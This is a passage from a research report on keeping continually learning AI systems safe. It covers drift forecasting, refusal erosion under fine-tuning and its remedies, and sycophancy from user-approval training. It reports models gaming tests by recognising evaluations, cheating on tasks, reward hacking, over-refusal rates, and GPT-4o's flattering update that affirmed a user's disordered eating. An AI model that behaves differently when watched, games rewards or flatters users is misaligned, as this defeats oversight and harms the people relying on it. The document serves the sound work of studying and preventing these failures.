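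For testing before release, they propose sandboxes in which many copies of the system learn from long series of simulated sessions. Evaluators could script the inputs, have simulated users react to the system's answers, or let the system choose its own next task. At regular intervals, evaluators would pause learning while they measure the system's capabilities and propensities, so that it doesn't learn from the tests.

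The sandbox runs would then provide training data for a forecasting model. Each training example would combine the system's state, the interactions that followed, and the profile that evaluators measured afterwards. Its forecasts could give developers time to pause a medical assistant's learning before the assistant lost its caution about privacy. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one existing forecasting model, which predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up within a single conversation.

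They acknowledge two obstacles that could defeat the plan. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction fails, as in weather forecasting. If the gap between two nearly identical copies doubles every ten sessions, it will be about 1,000 times as large after 100 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would then extend the useful forecast by only about 33 sessions.

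The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. An agent whose stored notes favour caution might keep writing cautious notes, while another copy that starts with a few careless notes might become steadily more careless. Every sandbox run could end in the safe pattern even if a rare series of inputs would lead to the unsafe one. If 300 independent runs all end safely, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of unsafe runs is still about 1%. That bound applies only to users like those in the simulation, and an attacker could deliberately search for inputs that lead to the unsafe pattern.

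Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers choose learning methods that avoid these problems. One option is a contractive update rule, which brings similar copies of a system closer together over time so that early differences fade. Developers can also limit a system's accumulated experience to the range over which forecasts are reliable, and pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer predict it. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that it may be impossible for a general-purpose system to avoid both chaos and multiple attractors, and argue that only experiments can settle the question.

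No experiments have tested the proposal yet, and measuring paths would require many replies. If evaluators followed 100 simulated customers, tested the system at ten points along each path, and wanted to detect a two-percentage-point fall in the refusal rate at every point with unpaired samples, they would need more than a million replies for that one property. Pooling the customers would require far fewer replies and would show whether the average system drifts, but it could miss the few systems that drift badly.

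### Models that recognise tests

Sandboxes, question batteries and audits are informative only if a model behaves in them as it does in ordinary use, but models can often tell tests from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones and asked which were which. For a random pair of one test and one real transcript, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months.

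A model may recognise a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted, and may do either without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that six open-weight models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in their activations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on an honesty test contained no sign that it had noticed. Counting how often a model mentions a test therefore gives little idea of how often it recognises one.

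The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results substantially. Giving it a false objective made its results worse.

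Some newer results are more worrying. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without one extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Adding the line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating rate from 57% to 53% and Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. The study took a few days and used a very obvious trap, and peralice calls it tentative. The line also revealed what the benchmark measured, so the result may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's findings.

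Recognition can distort a comparison of model versions. The newer model cheated less often than the older one, by 23 points without the line and 46 points with it. A developer whose test was as recognisable as the one with the line would have seen twice the improvement.

Comparing two versions of a model cancels out a bias only if the bias affects both equally, and an update can change how well a model recognises tests. Heidari and colleagues measured this recognition in Olmo 3, whose developers publish copies from each stage of training. The internal signal of recognition was already present after pretraining and became clearer after supervised fine-tuning, which is also a common way to update a model after release. A developer should therefore measure recognition in both versions and be suspicious of an apparent gain in safety if recognition has also risen.

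Kaplan's questions were easy to recognise as tests. Two AI judges rated how test-like they looked, giving an average of 6 out of 7. Drift was no larger or smaller on the more test-like self-interest questions than on the others, which suggests that recognising the test did not affect the result. Kaplan points out that this inference would not hold for a model that deliberately hid its drift.

Anthropic examines its models' activations for the effect of recognizing a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the company's finding that this awareness influenced a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether that influence made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't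 tell which way to correct the audit's results.

One remedy is deployment simulation, in which a developer takes the openings of past conversations with users, has a new model continue them, and counts how often it misbehaves. OpenAI reports that these realistic contexts seem to reduce test awareness significantly. The method works only for failures that are reasonably common in ordinary traffic, so a developer still needs targeted tests for rare dangers such as help with weapons. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

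Outside evaluators usually can't use this method on a company's own traffic, because the conversations are private. OpenAI has tried WildChat, a public collection of real chats, as a substitute. This substitute works less well for a system that keeps learning, because an old collection lacks both the memories the system has built up about a customer and the requests people have started to make because the system changed.

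## How ordinary training erodes refusals, and how to prevent it

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could unintentionally weaken a language model's refusals even when the training data was harmless. Deliberately harmful data weakened them faster, and as few as ten examples were enough. Harmless data is the harder problem for a system that learns after release, because a developer can try to screen out harmful examples, but the system still has to train on the rest.

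### How much damage harmless data does

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) imitated a service that customises a model using data customers upload. They safety-trained the base version of LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model, on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that sounded harmful. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the model on either school maths problems, Python programming, or labelling film reviews as positive or negative. To test the result, they sent it harmful requests from three standard collections and had another AI model judge the replies.

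The model answered 66.0% of the harmful requests after the maths training, 46.4% after the Python training and 6.2% after the film reviews. When a tenth of the training examples were harmful, these rose to 76.7%, 86.9% and 78.3% respectively.

These results probably overstate the risk for a commercial model, whose developer will have used far more than 10,000 safety examples. But newer models with their developers' own safety training also answered more harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned three of them on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, Qwen2.5-7B answered 36.7% of harmful requests, LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 44.2% and Qwen3-4B answered 16.6%. In a related test, the original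 Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B answered only 2.1% and 3.2%.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

Models lose refusals much faster than other things they have learned, and the fact that all neural networks forget doesn't explain the difference. In *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), three rounds of fine-tuning cut a model's safety score from 91.4 to 43.6, while its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 46.1 to 44.8. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one could be true.

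One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A reply to a dangerous request that opens with "I can't help" will usually continue as a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure, here is" will usually go on to help. Guo and colleagues recount that Qi and colleagues found in later work that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens. New training can therefore undo a refusal by changing only the opening. Maths training could do this by accident, because it teaches the model to start solving at once.

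This would also help explain why refusals can seem to collapse suddenly. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time, and each update lowers the log-odds of refusing, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1. The refusal rate then falls to 95%, 87%, 71% and 47%. The first update lowers the rate by about 3 percentage points and the fourth by about 24, although both change the log-odds by the same amount.

Refusal may also depend on a small part of the network's internal state. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in the activations that controlled whether a model refused, and later researchers found several such directions. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in the weights that LoRA trains. They measured how sensitive the model's answers to 500 safety examples were to changes in those weights. On average, about eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of the sensitivity,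 whereas for random training data the sensitivity was spread almost evenly over many directions.

The best evidence that these safety directions matter comes from blocking weight changes along them. When Guo and colleagues did this during new training, the model's final safety score was 79.6 instead of 43.6. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen directions would be a useful control, because any restriction on training might preserve some of the old behaviour.

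Another explanation, proposed by Jiaming Ji and colleagues in 2024, is that language models are elastic: further training tends to move them back towards how they behaved before safety training. In their theory, each dataset's influence is proportional to its size, and pretraining text is vastly larger than any collection of safety examples. They also found that the effect is stronger in larger models.

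Bach and colleagues asked which training examples cause this loss of refusals. For a single example, the gradient is the change in the weights that would most quickly raise the model's error on it, and training moves the weights the opposite way. The gradient is large when the model's own answer is far from the one in the training data. From 15,000 harmless instructions, they selected 3,000 to train each model on, choosing examples with large gradients, examples with gradients close to the median, or a random sample. They measured how often the trained model answered harmful requests, and its KL divergence from both the pretrained model and the aligned one (the version with its safety training intact).

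| Model | Training examples | Harmful requests answered | Divergence from pretrained model | Divergence from aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Middling gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
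| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Middling gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The examples with the largest gradients did the most damage and left the model closest to its pretrained behaviour, as the elastic theory predicts. Bach and colleagues found weaker evidence when they tested the theory more directly, by checking whether large gradients point from the aligned weights back towards the pretrained ones. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions) was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for medium-sized ones, and the middle layers showed no effect. So the size of an example's gradient predicts the damage fairly well, but the reason is less certain.

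The examples with large gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, such as classification. The training data gives a word or two where the model would have written a paragraph. On this account, an example's format can weaken refusals even if its content is harmless.

The results from Alssum and colleagues don't fit this neatly. Of their three tasks, labelling film reviews has the shortest answers, yet it did the least damage. A model that has learned to reply "positive" or "negative" may also give a label when someone asks for help making a weapon, and the judge may count that as safe. If so, the low figure shows only that the model had stopped answering questions properly.

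### Narrow training that spreads

Narrow training can also cause emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. Kaplan's models showed a similar effect after training on subtly harmful medical answers.

A plausible reason is that a general change can fit the training data as well as a narrow one. If every training example is a harmful answer about medicine, a model that learns to give harmful answers on any topic can fit the data as well as one that learns to give them only about medicine.

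Emergent misalignment is different from the loss of refusals, and a remedy for one may not work for the other. Training that repeatedly reinforces refusals of dangerous requests could preserve those refusals while the model becomes less honest or more likely to seek resources.

### Replaying safety examples

The simplest remedy is to mix safety examples into the new training data. Alssum and colleagues got their best overall results from a more elaborate version called dark experience replay (DER), which stores the model's own scores as well as the examples:

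1. Before the update, give the safe model a few hundred harmful requests. Save each request along with the scores (logits) that the model assigns to the possible next tokens in its refusal.
2. During the update, train on the new data and the saved requests together.
3. Minimise the total loss, which is the error on the new data plus λ times the squared difference between the model's current scores and the saved ones. The setting λ determines how much weight the old behaviour gets.

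Saving the model's token scores preserves more information than saving the text of a refusal, because the scores also show what the alternatives to each token were and how strongly it scored against them.

DER needed few saved examples. After maths training on 5,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, the model answered 2.3% of harmful requests with 250 saved examples and 3.5% with only 50. It answered 5.8% when safety examples were mixed in the ordinary way, without saved scores.

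Another variant, Refresh Learning, replays safety examples and makes the model briefly unlearn before each training step. The unlearning is supposed to stop the model from memorising old material too rigidly.

### Penalising changes to the model

Replay requires the developer to have the old data. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) replaces most of that requirement with a record of which weights the old behaviour depends on. During an update it minimises

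error on the new data + Σ (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ_i,safe)²,

where θ_i is the current value of weight i and θ_i,safe is its value before the update. F_i is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's behaviour on the safety examples is to that weight. Suppose one weight has an F of 100 and another has an F of 1. Moving either by 0.1 adds λ/2 times 1 to the total for the important weight, and only λ/2 times 0.01 for the other. Training can therefore change the unimportant weight much more cheaply.

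EWC has done poorly at protecting refusals. In the maths experiment by Alssum and colleagues, it only reduced the share of harmful requests answered from 66.0% to 44.8%. In the Python experiment, it cut the share from 46.4% to 8.7% but interfered with the training, leaving the model's programming score at 8.5% instead of 20.7%. Bach and colleagues found that EWC helped Qwen2.5-7B a good deal but LLaMA-3.1-8B very little. On HarmBench, LLaMA answered more harmful requests with EWC (31.0%) than without it (27.8%).

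One likely weakness of EWC is that it treats each weight separately. If refusal depends on a combination of many weights, small changes to all of them can seriously damage it, even though EWC penalizes each change only slightly.

Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the model's internal representations. It runs the safe model and the updated model on the same new training examples and penalises the squared difference between their final hidden states, the last activations before the output, so it needs no stored safety examples. With LwF, a model trained on harmless maths data answered 2.7% of harmful requests, but it answered 55.6% when harmful examples made up 20% of the training data.

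Alssum and colleagues' results for lightly contaminated data may contain an error. For all three tasks, they report exactly the same share of harmful requests answered after training on harmless data as after training on data that was 10% harmful, which is unlikely to happen by chance. A similar method also failed when Bach and colleagues penalised the KL divergence from the aligned model. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 33.5% of harmful requests, compared with 36.7% without the penalty.

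### Projecting gradients away from safety

Another group of methods leaves the loss alone and edits each training step. Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) works as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient g_new on a batch of new data and the gradient g_safe on stored safety examples.
2. Multiply the two vectors together (their dot product). If the result is positive or zero, the step won't make the model worse on the safety examples, so use g_new as it is.
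3. If the result is negative, remove the conflicting part by replacing g_new with g_new − (g_new · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) · g_safe.

If a model has only two weights, and g_safe is (1, 0) and g_new is (−3, 4), the dot product is −3, so the two conflict. Step 3 turns g_new into (0, 4), which keeps the change to the second weight and drops the change to the first.

The guarantee is exact only for very small steps and covers only the average over the stored examples, so the model can get worse on some requests while improving on others. With harmless data, A-GEM did almost as well as DER and reduced task performance even less. But with 10% harmful data, the model answered between 6.8% and 16.6% of harmful requests, depending on the task. Harmful examples teach the opposite of the safety examples, so removing the conflicting part of each update may leave little useful training.

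### Merging models

Merging happens after training. MagMax, the method that Alssum and colleagues tested, uses the base model and two later versions, one with safety training and one that has also learned the new task. For each weight, it finds which version moved further from the base model, multiplies that change by a scaling factor, and adds the result to the base model's weight.

The idea assumes that the largest change is the most important one, which may not be true if refusal depends on small changes to many weights. On maths, the merged model answered 16.0% of harmful requests, which is much better than ordinary fine-tuning but far worse than replay.

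A simpler approach averages the two sets of weights:

θ_merged = α · θ_before + (1 − α) · θ_after.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, tried this on three 7-billion-parameter models and found it did not reliably prevent forgetting. The results depended on how far training had moved the weights. For the reasoning model OpenThinker, the change was only 1.8% of the size of the original weights, and one of the averages slightly improved overall performance. For its successor, OpenThinker3, the change was about 20%, and the merged model often repeated words or phrases without giving an answer. A developer might therefore use averaging to limit forgetting from a small update, but it is a poor way to repair a model that has changed a great deal.

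### What the protection costs

The table gives Alssum and colleagues' results for LLaMA2-7B after training on harmless data. The figures for harmful requests show how many the model answered, so lower is better. The task scores show how well it learned the task.

| Method | Harmful requests after maths | Harmful requests after reviews | Harmful requests after Python | Maths score | Review score | Python score |
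|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% | 95.4% | 20.7% |
| DER (replay) | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 94.4% | 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning (replay) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 87.3% | 20.1% |
| A-GEM (projection) | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6% | 95.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC (weight penalty) | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% | 92.2% | 8.5% |
| LwF (penalty on internal states) | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% | 94.5% | 18.9% |
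| MagMax (merging) | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 22.8% | 90.4% | 14.6% |

The methods that use stored safety examples did best, and most of them lowered task performance by less than three points. The exception was Refresh Learning, which lost eight points on the film reviews.

Methods meant to preserve refusals can also cause over-refusal, which task scores don't measure. In the experiment with 10% harmful data, Alssum and colleagues also sent the models harmless requests that sounded dangerous. After ordinary fine-tuning on maths, the model refused only 1.3% of them, because it refused hardly anything. It refused 14.4% with DER, 3.0% with LwF, and 18.0% with Lisa, a method that alternates between safety training and task training.

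It's hard to say how much of this over-refusal DER caused, because the comparison leaves out the safe model's rate before fine-tuning. If that model already refused 14% of harmless requests, DER preserved an existing fault, but if it refused only 3%, DER made it considerably less useful. If over-refusal has risen above the reference model's rate, a developer who uses replay should include harmless requests among the saved examples.

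In the maths experiment, DER also reduced the share of harmful requests answered by two other models, from 83.7% to 7.1% for Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% for Gemma-2B. All three models are small, and they are old as of late 2026.

### Filtering the training data

If some harmless examples do much more damage than others, a developer can leave them out. Bach and colleagues filter each batch in four steps:

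1. Calculate the model's loss on every example, and drop those more than one standard deviation from the average. This removes about a third of the batch, including examples the model has already memorised and extreme outliers.
2. Calculate the size of the gradient for each remaining example.
3. Find the median.
4. Train only on the examples closest to it, up to 20% of the original batch.

They compared this filter with other methods over the same four harmless datasets. One of them, Orthogonal LoRA (O-LoRA), makes each new task change the weights in directions at right angles to those used for earlier tasks. The figures are the average share of harmful requests each model answered over the four stages.

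| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Middling gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Selecting examples at random helped only a little, so training on fewer examples doesn't fully explain the filter's success. Limiting how far each step can move the weights doesn't fully explain it either, because Qwen2.5-7B still answered 31.2% of harmful requests when Bach and colleagues capped the size of the gradients instead of removing examples. Keeping the examples with the smallest gradients gave the best protection, but task performance was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with mid-sized gradients, presumably because the model had less to learn from examples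 it already handled well.

The filter's main advantage is that it needs no safety examples, since a company that customises someone else's model may not have the original safety data. However, it increases computation by about 51%, and its protection is incomplete. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 10.2% of harmful requests on average, so the update would fail any strict margin. The results also varied widely between the four stages, with a standard deviation of 17 points for LLaMA.

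Discarding examples with large gradients could also remove what a user most wants the system to learn. A large gradient means that the model's answer was far from the desired one, as it is when a user corrects a serious mistake. The filter did no worse than ordinary training on average task scores, but those averages could hide the loss of a few important corrections.

### Five updates in a row

Most of these experiments involve one update or a handful, while a system that learns from use might have hundreds. Guo and colleagues designed SafeAnchor for repeated updates, and it combines several of the methods above:

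1. Take 500 examples of correct refusals and helpful answers, and find the directions in each LoRA layer that most affect the model's behaviour on them.
2. During training on a new subject, remove the part of each gradient that lies along those directions. In layers that matter less for safety, let some of it through.
3. Add a penalty, based on KL divergence, for changing the model's outputs on the safety examples.
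4. After training, test the model on 200 other harmful requests. If its refusal rate has fallen below 95% of the original, train for another 200 steps with safety examples mixed in, and repeat once if necessary.
5. Recalculate the safety directions on the updated model and combine them with the old ones before the next update.

They tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, both from 2023. The table shows Llama's safety score as the model learned five subjects in turn. SafeGrad, the strongest of the existing methods they tried, also uses projection to remove the parts of gradients that conflict with safety.

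| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

The score averages how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthful it is, and how free it is of social bias. A score of 81.6 therefore doesn't mean the model refused 81.6% of harmful requests, and a good result on bias could hide a bad one on refusals. After the models had been trained on three subjects, Guo and colleagues also attacked them by adding strings of text designed to break refusals. The model trained with SafeAnchor still refused 78.4% of the harmful requests, while the one trained with ordinary LoRA refused 31.2%.

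Guo and colleagues describe the decline under ordinary LoRA as accelerating, because the first three subjects lowered the score by 13.1, 16.8 and 17.9 points. The apparent acceleration may be an effect of the scale. Treating the score as a rate and converting it to log-odds gives drops of 1.1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 for the five subjects, so on that scale each did less damage than the one before. The conversion is rough, since the score combines three measures, but it gives no reason to think that a model becomes more fragile with every update.

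SafeAnchor's losses are much smaller but show little sign of stopping. Each subject after the first added a loss of between 1.8 and 2.7 points. A developer who compared each version only with the previous one, and tolerated a loss of up to 3 points, would have approved all five updates while the total loss grew to 9.8 points. Another ten subjects at the same rate would add nearly 20 more.

The penalty in step 3 may contribute to this, because it compares the new model with the version just before it. Once an update has weakened a refusal, the next penalty preserves the weakened refusal. Comparing every update with the original model might slow the decline, and it would be easy to test. The check in step 4 does compare the new model with the original, but it covers only refusals and triggers extra training only after they fall by 5%. It triggered extra training after only 3 of the 15 updates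 in the three-subject experiment.

Projection provided most of the protection, but strictly blocking the safety directions reduced the average task score from 62.7 to 58.3. Relaxing the block in less important layers raised the safety score from 79.6 to 82.4 and recovered more than half of the lost task performance. The penalty and the final check added another 2.8 points of safety. The order of the subjects hardly mattered, and the results were similar on Mistral.

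SafeAnchor did far better than mixing in safety examples, but Guo and colleagues didn't compare it with DER. Alssum and colleagues tested DER on only one update after the safety training. We don't yet know which method would hold up better over many updates.

In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) studied repeated updates to models small enough to run on a laptop. They trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, each with about a billion parameters or fewer, on three tasks in turn: classifying central bank statements, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems. Each task had only 500 examples. After each stage, they measured the KL divergence from the original model on a fixed set of prompts held out from training.

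The arithmetic task consistently caused the largest increase in divergence, and Gemma drifted the most. In some cases the fixed prompts revealed harmful changes that did not show up in the task scores. The measure covers only the first token after each prompt, but that is a good place to look for refusals. It takes little compute, so a developer could run it on a fixed set of dangerous requests after every personal update and save the full refusal test for models that have drifted.

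### Evidence that models forget less than expected

Harmon and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about forgetting in general. They compared nearly 30 models before and after the kinds of further training that developers commonly use, including specialisation in code or maths, instruction tuning and training on worked reasoning. For each multiple-choice question they recorded whether a model went from right to wrong. They then subtracted the number of such changes that lucky guesses would produce:

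forgetting = share that went from right to wrong − (1 − a_before) · (1 − a_after) / (k − 1),

where a_before and a_after are the accuracy before and after training, and k is the number of options. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, guessing accounts for about 2 percentage points of the changes.

Forgetting was mostly low (under 10% of questions) or moderate (10% to 20%), well below what earlier research on continual learning had suggested. Larger models usually forgot less. Reinforcement learning and training on fixed examples led to similar amounts of forgetting, but models trained on a mixture of subjects generally kept more of their old knowledge than those trained only on maths or code.

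The findings disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. Harmon and colleagues found forgetting of 0.9% to 19.5% in their safety and truthfulness category, which consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as business ethics, common misconceptions and safety. These questions test what a model knows about safety, which is a capability, while refusal is a propensity. A model can pick the safe option from a list and still write instructions for a weapon when asked, so both findings can be correct for the same model.

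The training data also differed. Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned on a single narrow task, and Harmon and colleagues found the most forgetting when training was similarly narrow. Their worst case on safety was OpenMath2, a Llama model trained on a very large set of maths problems. It lost the correct answers to 19.5% of the questions, more than half of the 36.3% it had genuinely known. At the other extreme, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the small LIMO reasoning dataset lost 2.9% and gained 5.0%. Both sets of results indicate that a large amount of narrow training is risky.

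Findings on the effect of model size seem to conflict. Ji and colleagues found that larger models have a stronger tendency to revert to pretrained behaviour, which would make their refusals more fragile. But Harmon and colleagues found that safety forgetting after the same light reasoning training fell from 7.5% in a 7-billion-parameter model to 4.5% in a 32-billion-parameter model. The experiments on refusals described here used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they can't settle the question.

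Many of the models in the comparison by Harmon and colleagues are public, so anyone could test the earlier and later versions on the same harmful requests. If refusals survived in the broadly trained models but failed in the narrowly trained ones, developers would have a good reason to mix general material into every update. A coding assistant that retrains only on programmers' reactions would be among the systems that most need it.

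## Learning from user approval

In the fine-tuning experiments, training on harmless data accidentally weakened refusals. When a system trains on its users' reactions, the training signal itself can also reward the wrong behaviour, because people sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them or for others.

### The training loop and its objective

Online RLHF repeats reinforcement learning on feedback from people who are using the model. One round has four steps:

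1. Release the current model and record how users react, for example with a thumbs-up or by keeping a suggested edit.
2. Train a reward model to predict those reactions.
3. Adjust the main model's weights so that its answers score higher.
4. Test the new version, release it and start again.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective of step 3 as maximising the average of

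r(x, y) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ),

where x is a user's request, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the approval that the reward model predicts. The model in training is π, the reference model is π_ref, and β sets the price of moving away from it. Without this penalty, training could push the model towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward in a way its developer did not intend. As of 2026, most RLHF systems still use a penalty of this kind, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

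The problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to study flattery. With β as the weight of the penalty (they use its inverse), the best possible model gives each answer with probability

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. If one kind of answer scores g points more than another, training therefore multiplies the odds of giving it by exp(g/β).

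Suppose the reference model flatters a mistaken user 10% of the time, flattery scores 0.5 points more than a correction, and β is 1. The odds of flattery rise by a factor of 1.65, so the trained model flatters 15.5% of the time. If the reference model and reward stay the same, more rounds of training will not raise that figure.

### When the reference model moves

Replacing the reference model with the newest version after every round removes this limit. In the same example, the model then flatters 58% of the time after five rounds and 94% after ten. The KL divergence between consecutive versions never exceeds about 0.03, but the divergence from the original reaches about 2.

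*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. If the reward stays the same, k rounds with the reference replaced each round lead to the same optimum as a single round with the penalty β/k. Ten rounds are therefore equivalent to one round with a tenth of the penalty. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise that Meta uses for the chat models behind its AI characters. The reference is a moving average of the initial and later versions, so it still changes, but more slowly.

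Replacing the reference can nevertheless make a model better at its task. Ackermann and colleagues trained four small models to summarise online posts and measured how often a judge preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones. The judge preferred a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's summaries 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference and 78.1% with a replaced one. Two other models improved by 8 and 16 points, and the fourth did about equally well either way. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to longer training in each round, which, as a side effect, settles the model in regions where the reward model is more accurate. On a test of general instructions, replacing the reference had no consistent advantage over the ordinary penalty.

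Collecting fresh feedback in each round also helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) estimates that splitting the same amount of training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the true score in proportion to log(k). Going from 5 rounds to 25 would add as much as going from 1 to 5. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that the gains levelled off after about three rounds and that reward hacking shrank but never disappeared. Restarting from the base model each round was the most robust method, though it left less room for improvement.

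The summarising experiment and these simulations used a second reward model as the ground truth. New labels from that model correct the previous round's errors, but new approval from users may repeat them if people like flattery as much in later rounds as in the first.

### When approval increases sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues showed that this kind of training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. The shift is largest when the original model gives both kinds of answer about equally often, and it almost vanishes when that model nearly always corrects the user.

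Because of the exponential, a few very popular answers can affect training more than the average score does. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief half the time. Every correction scores 1, while agreeing answers score 0 nine times in ten and 5 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.5. With a heavy penalty (β = 10), one round of training lowers the rate of agreement to 49%. If the developer replaces the reference model after each round, the rate returns to 50% after three rounds and reaches 85% after ten. A developer who tested only the first update would conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy.

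Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that rewards often favoured agreement, and that sycophancy then moved in the direction the theory predicts. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy at the original model's level. This requires someone to recognise which of the users' beliefs are false, but nobody labels them in a live service.

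### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is the best-known case of learning from user approval going wrong in a live product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger, which it supplied.

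OpenAI combined several changes in one model, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. It had developed them separately, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.6 points. Either change alone leaves the candid answer 0.4 points ahead, but together they put the flattering answer 0.2 points ahead, and training moves the model towards it. OpenAI offers its explanation only as an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of the model with and without the thumbs-up reward, so it is unknown how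 much that reward contributed.

Before release, the combined model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in A/B tests, which give a new version to a random group of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, already discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI chose the favourable user data over the testers' impressions and later called this the wrong decision.

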